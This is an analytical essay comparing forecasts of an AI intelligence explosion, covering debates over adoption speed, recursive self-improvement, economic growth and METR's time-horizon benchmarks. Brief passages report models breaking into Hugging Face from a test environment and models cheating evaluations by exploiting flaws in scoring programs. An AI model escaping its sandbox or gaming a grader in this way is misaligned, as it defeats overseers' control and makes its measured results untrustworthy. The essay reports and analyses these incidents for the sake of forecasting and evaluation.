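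Narayanan thinks much of AI is about to enter this slower kind of loop. He argues in his World Bank slides that language models have learned from the internet and must now learn by doing. If he is right, slow adoption will hold back the first stage as well as the last, because the most useful lessons will come from real workplaces. This challenges the explosion view more than arguments about hospital procurement do, because it implies that AI companies can't finish developing AI in their own data centres.

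The AI Futures Project replies that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took two decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and that nobody has given a reason why this must continue. More efficient learning would remove that part of the delay. But a regulator also wants to know how often a car kills someone, and fatal crashes are so rare that measuring their rate takes a great many miles, however quickly the car learned.

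### Benchmarks, AGI and superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on benchmark scores because benchmarks measure only the first of these stages. AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, so even a model that did it instantly would shorten a project by only about a third, however high its benchmark scores.

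This calculation assumes that AI won't do the deciding and delivering, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think it will. Narayanan responds that AI does much better where results are easy to check, and that somebody has to understand the code well enough to take responsibility for it. But that responsibility comes from law and custom, and a company under enough pressure from competitors might drop the requirement.

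Narayanan expects human work to shift towards specifying what AI should do and supervising how it does it. He compares this to the work of a crane operator, who controls the machine that does the lifting. As evidence that jobs survive automation, he notes that the number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Translators' employment has stayed roughly stable even though AI nearly matched them almost a decade ago. Narayanan concedes in his slides that no identified skill at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain why they still have jobs. He infers that a job is more than a bundle of tasks. The profession may also just be slow to change, in which case its survival would be temporary.

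If progress passes through four stages, no single invention should have sudden effects. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument about AGI in a May 2025 essay, "AGI is not a milestone", which they summarize on the index page *At a glance* as saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. In his keynote, Narayanan went further and argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence don't imply one another, though people tend to expect them together.

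He thinks AGI may already be here in the economic sense, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades with no further improvement, as people made them more reliable, connected them to other systems and changed the rules on their use. So he can agree with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that AGI has arrived while expecting no sudden change to follow. But his point about implication supports his forecast less than it first seems to, because recursive self-improvement could make superintelligence much more likely even if it doesn't guarantee it.

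Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They say intelligence doesn't lie on a single scale along which a machine could overtake everyone. They also don't think biology is what limits people at most tasks. A modern person has much the same brain as someone from the ancient past, but would look superintelligent to them because of better learning and tools. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. At some tasks, no mind could do much better than people do. Chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast for a year from today, and they suspect that many human problems, including political forecasting, have similar limits.

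The AI Futures Project answers the point about scales with a 2017 spoof in which Garfinkel and colleagues "proved" that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because size might mean height, weight or volume, and these can disagree. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person by all three measures. Similarly, an AI could be better than people at so many things that the choice of scale stopped mattering. This reply works against the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't address the claim that some tasks have a ceiling. The argument about tools also has a gap, because a person working with AI outperforms the AI alone only if the person still adds something.

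### Who adopts AI first

In its main objection to the stages, the AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious institutions, which matter little because the boldest users set the pace. A sepsis tool required a hospital's management to hold meetings, sign a contract and train the staff, whereas a doctor can use a chatbot on a phone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Scott Alexander, a physician who co-wrote *AI 2027*, found the number believable from his own experience.

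Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is weak evidence of how much people use it or for what. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. That is less than a sixth of the other figure, probably because the questions differed, and neither figure settles the argument. Doctors don't need permission to consult a chatbot, so they can start using AI quickly, but they do need permission to reorganise a hospital.

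A harder objection to answer is that the adopters who matter most in *AI 2027* are governments, armed forces and, above all, AI companies. Most of the limits in the table hardly apply to these companies, which are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and start using new models at once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that faster research at AI companies wouldn't speed up the rest of the world, because better technical design can't overcome obstacles outside the AI system. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help remove those obstacles too, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The disagreement here is about how much power a very capable system would have over institutions, rather than about adoption.

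Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project about sudden jumps less than they seem to. They predict that AI's share of AI research will increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project also predicts a continuous increase, but a much steeper one. Showing that change happens without sudden jumps therefore doesn't help decide between the two forecasts.

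### Is the view too weak to be wrong?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique published on Substack, makes this a general objection. It grants that the labour market may change slowly but treats the pace of change as the wrong question, since gradual effects don't show that AI is the same kind of technology as earlier ones. The logic is sound, because the hyperbolic curve described earlier is almost indistinguishable from an exponential for its first two years, and a technology that spreads slowly could still be unlike anything before it.

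Narayanan and Kapoor would say that they are recommending that people treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and that they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones. This answers the charge of misclassification, but the recommendation is sound only if there are good reasons to expect the limits on earlier technologies to apply to AI.

Other critics object mainly to the word "normal". Ethan Zuckerman, in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), is sympathetic to the essay but thinks AI is too hard to understand to be called normal. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* thinks the future Narayanan describes, in which AI takes over ever larger portions of human occupations, is too strange for the label. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, writing that in an ideal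 world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology", but that this title wouldn't have conveyed what they were arguing against.

They also accept, up to a point, that their thesis is close to a tautology. The basic thesis is that a long chain of causes connects better AI to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so there are many points at which to intervene. They call this "a very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost self-evident. They state it because people with the opposite worldview find the opposite equally obvious.

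But the chain by itself is compatible with an explosion. In *AI 2027*, people also deploy AI before it changes the world, and they do so within months. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and claim that the later stages will take decades and that more capable AI won't shorten them much. That is a strong claim, and it needs support beyond the tautology that deployment comes before impact.

### What would count against it

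Interest in the essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, found this strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow however good new models are, because habits and institutions change slowly. They therefore don't treat a weak model as support for their view, or think a breakthrough should count against it. If anything, they regard GPT-5 as a success, since OpenAI had concentrated on making it easier to use.

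This is consistent, but it excludes the evidence that most people follow, so the view needs other tests. One test, suggested by their stages, is whether most firms in a large industry reorganise around AI within a few years and productivity figures show the results. If that happened, adaptation would not be taking decades. Narayanan has offered a narrower test. According to a commenter in the same forum discussion, he told the magazine Asterisk that he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. People could disagree about whether a given product meets that description.

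Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system that would detect when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They acknowledge that their claims about outside barriers will face a much harder test once that happens. Both camps predict that unreliable agents will have slow effects, so most of the evidence so far fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that if they are wrong, they will be wrong about all of it, because the parts of their view depend on each other.

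The clearest condition for giving up the "normal technology" label came out of Kapoor and Narayanan's work with their opponents. In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. That November, both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

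The statement depends on the concept of "strong AGI", which the signatories define as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It could do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides broadly agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI. People whose tasks it automates will probably find other tasks, and automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck. Kokotajlo's side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if the last steps towards it take a long time.

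Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This is a real commitment, but it leaves room for dispute because it requires deployment as well as development. They also regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, and don't believe it could be built purely in a laboratory, so an AI that succeeded at everything in tests but hadn't yet proved capable in the real world might not count. They think their framework could still be useful if strong AGI arrived gradually over a longer period.

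The two sides agree on a good deal else:

- AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- Even in 2029, AI might still fail at simple errands, such as booking a flight to Paris.
- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so AI must not control critical systems.
- A secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

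They differ over what follows from the first two. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* side gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). Its forecasts for automated AI research have since moved earlier.

Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks doubtful, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. One can object that mathematics isn't science, or that people chose the problem, but few readers of the statement would have expected a result this close to a counterexample within a year.

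### What changed in 2026

In his keynote of 9 July 2026, Narayanan kept the four stages and the forecast of decades but changed his treatment of recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, he and Kapoor had said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it and that their thesis would hold even if it happened. But they conceded in a footnote that the thesis might be wrong, and that it was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved recursive self-improvement.

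By July, Narayanan was saying that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, a qualification that had earlier been in a footnote and was now part of the first claim of his talk. He named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause of a discontinuity and described it as achievable in the laboratory.

He said he wasn't very worried about it, because the term covers such different things. At one extreme, an AI proposes thousands of small changes to its own design, tests them and keeps those that work, which he considers little more than an old technique for tuning software. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide whose ideas feed into the field. He expects near-term systems to improve what is easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, but not creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He called his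 explanations for this gap hypotheses that needed evidence. The TasteVal results described earlier suggest that researchers can score at least part of this creative judgement, and that AI does well on that part.

He gave the talk before AI's mathematical successes of the autumn and before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Under his and Kapoor's rule, the mathematical successes are not evidence either way. The breach is more of a problem for their view, because they hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, and these models were still in a test environment. They could answer that an agent able to reach other people's computers has in effect already been deployed. But that would mean a laboratory can deploy AI by accident, before any hospital, regulator or customer has a chance to slow it down.

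## Other positions: missing abilities, broad automation and slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main obstacles to rapid change lie in firms, laws and habits rather than in the AI system. Other critics think today's AI lacks something that scaling up won't supply. Others expect enormous change but disagree with the explosion view about where it will start or how long it will take. One person thinks the dispute distracts from AI safety.

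### Do today's systems lack something essential?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs. He considers large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, sets out his supporting calculation. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about three bytes each. That is somewhat under 100 terabytes, nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in slightly more than 100 terabytes through sight. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

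Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because one second of sight is usually much like the next. People born blind also grow up to reason as well as anyone else. If AI does need to learn from sight, companies could train it on video. LeCun estimates, in a quote in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, that people upload that much data to YouTube in about half an hour.

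He thinks more video wouldn't help without a different method. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which works because the number of possible words is limited. Video is continuous and contains details nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. LeCun therefore wants to build "world models" that ignore such noise, predict what matters and use the predictions to plan. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that his company has raised $1.03 billion for this, so he too has a commercial interest in being right.

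Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, an intelligence explosion could begin without world models. He accepts that language models are good at programming and mathematics, and he repeated this in Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics, so an AI that can't do physical tasks might still design a successor that can.

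He also says that AI agents must predict the consequences of their actions and that language models can't, which would count more directly against the explosion view if true. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which is hard to do without some way of anticipating, at least inside a computer, what each step will lead to.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make a different objection in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, but the weights stay fixed while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the experience. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of energy. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that AI already produces training data and writes code for its own supporting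 software, but point out that people start each of these processes.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require a model to edit itself, however. I. J. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, and human researchers have improved AI without changing their own brains. If a model writes the code, prepares the data and chooses the experiments for the next training run, its successor gets the improvements. Requiring a person to start each run would hardly slow the process.

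Training time could still limit how fast an explosion goes. If each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes at least three months to train, capability could grow at most 16-fold a year. That would be very fast, but the doubling time would stop shrinking at three months, so growth would be exponential rather than hyperbolic.

Bostrom, quoted by The Week, describes the same weakness by comparing current AI to a brilliant, well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". He nevertheless sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. An AI can keep written notes between sessions, and a new training run can build in lessons from the old model's work. A company could also combine lessons from thousands of workplaces, which no human recruit can do, but it would need access to those workplaces' records, and a hospital or law firm might refuse.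 AI companies already own their own research records, so forgetting is probably a smaller handicap in AI research than in most other jobs.

Riemer and Peter, like Narayanan and Kapoor, deny that intelligence has a single scale, since AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Marcus agrees that there is no single scale, and he doubts there will be one moment that later generations call the singularity. He thinks superintelligence most likely won't arrive this decade.

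Marcus's evidence is ten tasks from a bet he made about 18 months earlier with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. AI as good as the best humans should be able to do all ten, and in July 2026 Marcus counted at most two that existing systems could do. He has a stake in the result, and he made the count before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The test is also much broader than the explosion view requires, because an AI could fail eight of the tasks and still do most of the work of AI research. To show that an explosion is far off, Marcus would need to show that AI research depends on the missing abilities.

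### An explosion through ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect explosive growth to start with AI automating ordinary jobs across the economy, rather than with AI improving AI. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they predict that AI will take over these jobs gradually. The extra output could then pay for more chips and machines, which would do still more work. They think this loop, which they call a "general automation explosion", might make the economy grow at least ten times as fast as it does now.

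Their argument starts with the sources of past growth. Between 1988 and 2022, US output per hour worked rose by about 1.9% a year. Private research and development (R&D) contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research contributed about as much again, so together they account for roughly a fifth of the growth. Extra equipment and other capital explained about half. American firms and governments also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so most of the value of an AI that can replace workers would come from work other than research.

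These figures describe an economy in which research effort grew slowly. R&D's share of past growth is a poor guide to what would happen if research effort grew a thousandfold, which is the question that interests people who expect an intelligence explosion. Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology that automated only R&D would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. Their case therefore depends on two further claims.

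The first is that AI research would run short of computing power for experiments. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If that figure held for researchers and chips, and the two initially mattered equally, even an unlimited number of AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would speed up research only about fivefold. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there would be no ceiling. Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is only a reason for caution.

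They also claim that research is harder to automate than it looks. They list 14 tasks that medical scientists do, such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, and judge that only six can be done with abstract reasoning alone. They infer that AI will replace much of the general workforce before it can fully replace researchers. This is a good argument about medicine, but AI researchers work at computers, so an AI company could automate its own research while medical laboratories still needed people.

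Events since then don't fit the order they predicted very well. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* observed in July 2026 that AI had begun to take on mathematicians' work before truck drivers', while employment in long-distance trucking was slightly higher than a decade earlier. But mathematicians still had jobs too, and solving famous problems is only part of what a researcher does.

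If Erdil and Barnett are right, the public will have plenty of warning, because several waves of job losses will come before any dramatic acceleration in science. They expect these losses to change public opinion profoundly. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, calls their claim "big-if-true", because people thinking about AI so often assume that an intelligence explosion will come before an industrial one. The disagreement is more about this order than about how capable AI will eventually be. One of the two co-authors wrote, in a comment under the LessWrong copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, that AI would match or exceed people in virtually every domain in the long run.

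### The right direction at a slower pace

Dan Williams calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". He says responsible sceptics expect slower self-improvement, more uneven and less powerful superintelligence, and more gradual effects on the world than people who predict an intelligence explosion do. They don't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete or predict that progress is about to stop. Williams told Mounk in *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us* that he still expects a revolution at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a much shorter time.

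One of his general reasons is that extraordinary things rarely happen, so a forecast of the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a reasonable starting point, but it gets weaker as evidence comes in. If someone gave an explosion a 1% chance, and then saw evidence ten times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't, they should raise their estimate to about 9%. They would still be a sceptic, but 9% is a high chance of something so large. Williams agrees that the sceptics' uncertainty should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

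The economist Tyler Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, is optimistic about AI but expects the rest of the economy to limit its effects. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he argues, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast regulators can approve them. He also expects slow parts of the economy to matter more as the fast parts improve, an effect economists call cost disease. Once AI makes some goods very cheap, people spend a larger share of their money on things like schooling and government services, so those slow-growing sectors increasingly determine overall growth.

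Cowen adds that in some kinds of teamwork the worst performer sets the standard for everyone. When people and AI work together, he argues, the people will soon be the worst performers, and much of the AI's extra intelligence will go to waste. He writes more generally in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) that the stronger AI gets, the more the weaknesses of everything else hold it back.

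He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which he thinks would make the world very different within a few decades. But an economy that grows by 2.5% a year for 30 years ends up only about 16% larger than one that grows by 2%. For the world to look very different, AI would have to change life in ways that output figures mostly don't measure.

In a January 2025 interview, Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth would ever reach 2%. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would agree that it would take a long time. It took more than 3,000 years, but the farmer would have been wrong to think it could never happen. Human bottlenecks also matter only where people remain in the process. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations in which the machine doesn't need to collaborate with humans.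 If AI research becomes one of those, the bottlenecks he describes would slow the effects of an explosion but not prevent the explosion itself.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an older argument for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, people will build and use AI that is merely very powerful. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

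Gradual change in this sense can still be very fast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy now grows about 3% a year. Suppose output takes eight years to double, then four, then two, then one. This path satisfies Christiano's condition, and after 15 years the economy is 16 times its original size. The path is also a hyperbolic curve of the kind described earlier, and if the pattern continued, output would mathematically reach infinity one year later.

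In Tom Davidson's model, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, change is also gradual but fast. AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

Governments could watch economic statistics for Christiano's condition, but the warning might come too late. In mid-2026, productivity growth was healthy but unremarkable, despite AI's successes in mathematics. If AI keeps improving much faster than firms adopt it, it could become superhuman inside a laboratory before world output has doubled over a four-year period. AI would then have improved gradually, as Christiano expected, but he would be wrong that the economy would show it. An explosion by 2028, which some people forecast, would almost certainly be a fast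 takeoff by his definition, because growth is still near its usual rate.

### Is the explosion the right thing to argue about?

Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued on 20 November 2026 that the debate over an explosion is a poor way to think about AI safety. He takes no firm side on whether one will happen, but he thinks that if one is possible, it will happen, and that slowing AI down would only postpone it. If AI progressed at half the speed, an explosion due in 2032 would come in 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith doesn't believe one is achievable because whoever continues gains too large an advantage, as Vinge argued in 1993. He also thinks alignment research would fall hopelessly behind once an explosion began.

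Smith dismisses the extra five years too quickly. They would come before the explosion, while progress was still steady, and he accepts that slowing down might help alignment research catch up under those conditions. That research might not finish in time, but a delay would be worth much more if it could.

Smith argues more convincingly that an intelligence explosion isn't the only danger. Nobody counts the leap in mathematics that changed Patel's mind as an explosion. If steady progress can do this much, proving that there will be no explosion wouldn't show that AI is safe. Smith also doubts that output would rise smoothly even if AI progressed smoothly. Electrification and computer-controlled machines brought rapid gains to a firm or industry once they were worth adopting, but the gains soon levelled off. Many such bursts at different times could add up to the steady national growth that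 Cowen emphasises, while workers in each industry experienced much more abrupt change.

The table compares these positions, along with the explosion view and the normal-technology view, on the five premises of the argument for an imminent explosion. A dash means no clear stated view. Bostrom has no row because his remarks concern present systems.

| Position | AI soon does most AI research | Copies multiply research effort | Limits don't cancel the gain | AI far exceeds people | The world changes quickly |
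|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion view | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Doubted | – | – | Rejected | Rejected |
| LeCun | Doubted | – | – | Rejected for language models | – |
| Marcus | – | – | – | Doubted for this decade | Doubted |
| Riemer and Peter | Doubted | – | – | Rejected | – |
| Erdil and Barnett | Doubted | Accepted | Doubted | Accepted in the long run | Accepted, through broad automation |
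| Williams | Doubted | – | Doubted | Doubted | Doubted |
| Cowen | – | – | – | Accepted | Rejected |
| Christiano | – | – | – | Accepted | Accepted, after years of visible change |
| Smith | – | – | – | Accepted, even without an explosion | Doubted |

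## What progress on tasks and benchmarks shows

Forecasts of an imminent intelligence explosion rely heavily on one chart from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. It plots the length of tasks that AI can complete, which has risen steeply since 2019. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called the underlying test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin thinks the test provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

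### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years. Models fail nearly every question on a new benchmark at first, but later answer nearly all of them correctly, and the scores then no longer show which models are better. Scores on successive benchmarks also can't be combined into a single trend, because each benchmark has its own scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by grading every task by how long it takes a skilled person.

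METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from about a second to many hours. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent then tries every task six times. METR plots the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that here falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

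The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−b·log₂(h/t))), where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time tasks double in length.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than four hours, so the exponent is −1.2 and the model succeeds about 77% of the time. It reaches 80% on tasks about 2.3 doublings shorter, so its 80% horizon is about 48 minutes. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of just over a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

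The four hours in a four-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI works unattended, as people often assume. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Narayanan complained that agent benchmarks don't distinguish consistent success from luck. METR's repeated runs do allow that distinction, although it isn't visible in the headline number.

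### The series and its doubling times

The table takes its figures for GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* and the rest from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
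| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about once every six months from the first row to the last. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months for models released up to March 2025, which multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 a year. Progress has been faster since 2024, and METR estimated in its January 2026 update that the doubling time for that period was 89 days, which multiplies the horizon by about 17 a year.

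Some of the apparent acceleration came from changes to the test. Before the January update, which added longer tasks, METR's estimate for the same period was 109 days. METR also recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured. Its March 2026 analysis described a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress at the recent pace.

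On most readings, progress has been faster since 2024, but the doubling time hasn't kept shrinking as it would in an intelligence explosion. When METR compared curves on its data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace largely to reinforcement learning, which companies were expanding quickly from a small base. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. If that explanation is right, AI progress moved from a slow exponential to a faster one with little or no help from research done by AI.

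Even an infinite horizon might not mean much. Benjamin Todd, founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the trend to steepen eventually, because an AI that can plan and correct itself over several weeks should manage several months too. A commenter replied that being able to handle multi-week tasks doesn't make junior programmers able to run a project lasting years. But if the first argument is right, an AI could eventually succeed at more than half of tasks of any length. Its 50% horizon would then be infinite, although its ability would still be finite and it might still fail four times in ten.

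### When the tasks run out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if its suite includes tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. METR acknowledged in its February 2026 progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Even the enlarged suite had only 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for that model therefore ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR warned people that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

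The 80% horizons are shorter and so easier to measure, but they make some of the rise look less dramatic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which is about the same as for older models. Its 50% horizon is nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, compared with five times in the worked example. The model had a flatter curve, meaning it completed some long tasks but still failed a fair number of short ones. Commenters under *METR Time Horizons* disagreed about whether the two measures had really diverged or the 50% figures were noisy.

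Cheating changes the estimates even more. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses software and human reviewers to find such runs, then rescores them. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Those figures are more than four doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the fastest recent rate.

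The gap is so wide because rescoring the longest tasks moves the part of the curve with the fewest data points. When nearly every long task is marked as a success, the curve has hardly begun to fall by the end of the suite, so estimating where it crosses 50% requires extrapolating far beyond the longest tasks. Neither number is the model's true horizon, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it would have solved the task honestly.

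METR tries to repair the suite in its newest results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) adds an index called the MCI to the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some are more open-ended. AI's abilities have continued to grow exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

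The models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised, and welcomed the move to more creative tests.

The best model's lead over human experts on TasteVal is consistent with these failures, because TasteVal supplies the research problem, while a model designing a test for METR has to work out what is worth measuring. How strongly METR's result counts against the models also depends on how many human proposals the same staff would have accepted.

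Progress is also getting harder to measure, and money alone won't fix this. Longer tasks cost more because METR has to pay someone to spend days on each one, but open-ended tasks also need human judges, who may disagree. The tasks that matter most for automating research are among the hardest to score.

### Epoch's index and saturated benchmarks

To avoid depending on one suite, Epoch AI combines scores from 37 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Todd writes. The index gives each model a single number on a scale that sets the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Like METR's data, it shows faster progress from early 2024. That agreement is reassuring because the ECI covers more than coding, though the two measures share some bias. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several metrics, and the three that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted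 both fields, and computers can check answers in both. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

Todd also used the index to check whether Claude Mythos Preview had departed from the post-2024 trend. Outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch's scale, while Anthropic's internal version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. He thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was a more likely explanation than AI speeding up its own development.

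Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. A model line that gains the same number of points every year therefore looks linear on the ECI and exponential on the time horizon. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that neither scale is obviously the right one. Each degree on a thermometer means the same amount of extra heat, but nobody has built an equivalent scale for ability. The trends show that new models do things old ones couldn't, and at a fairly regular pace. They don't show how much more capable one model is than another in any absolute sense, so they can't supply the value of p in the growth equation from the first section.

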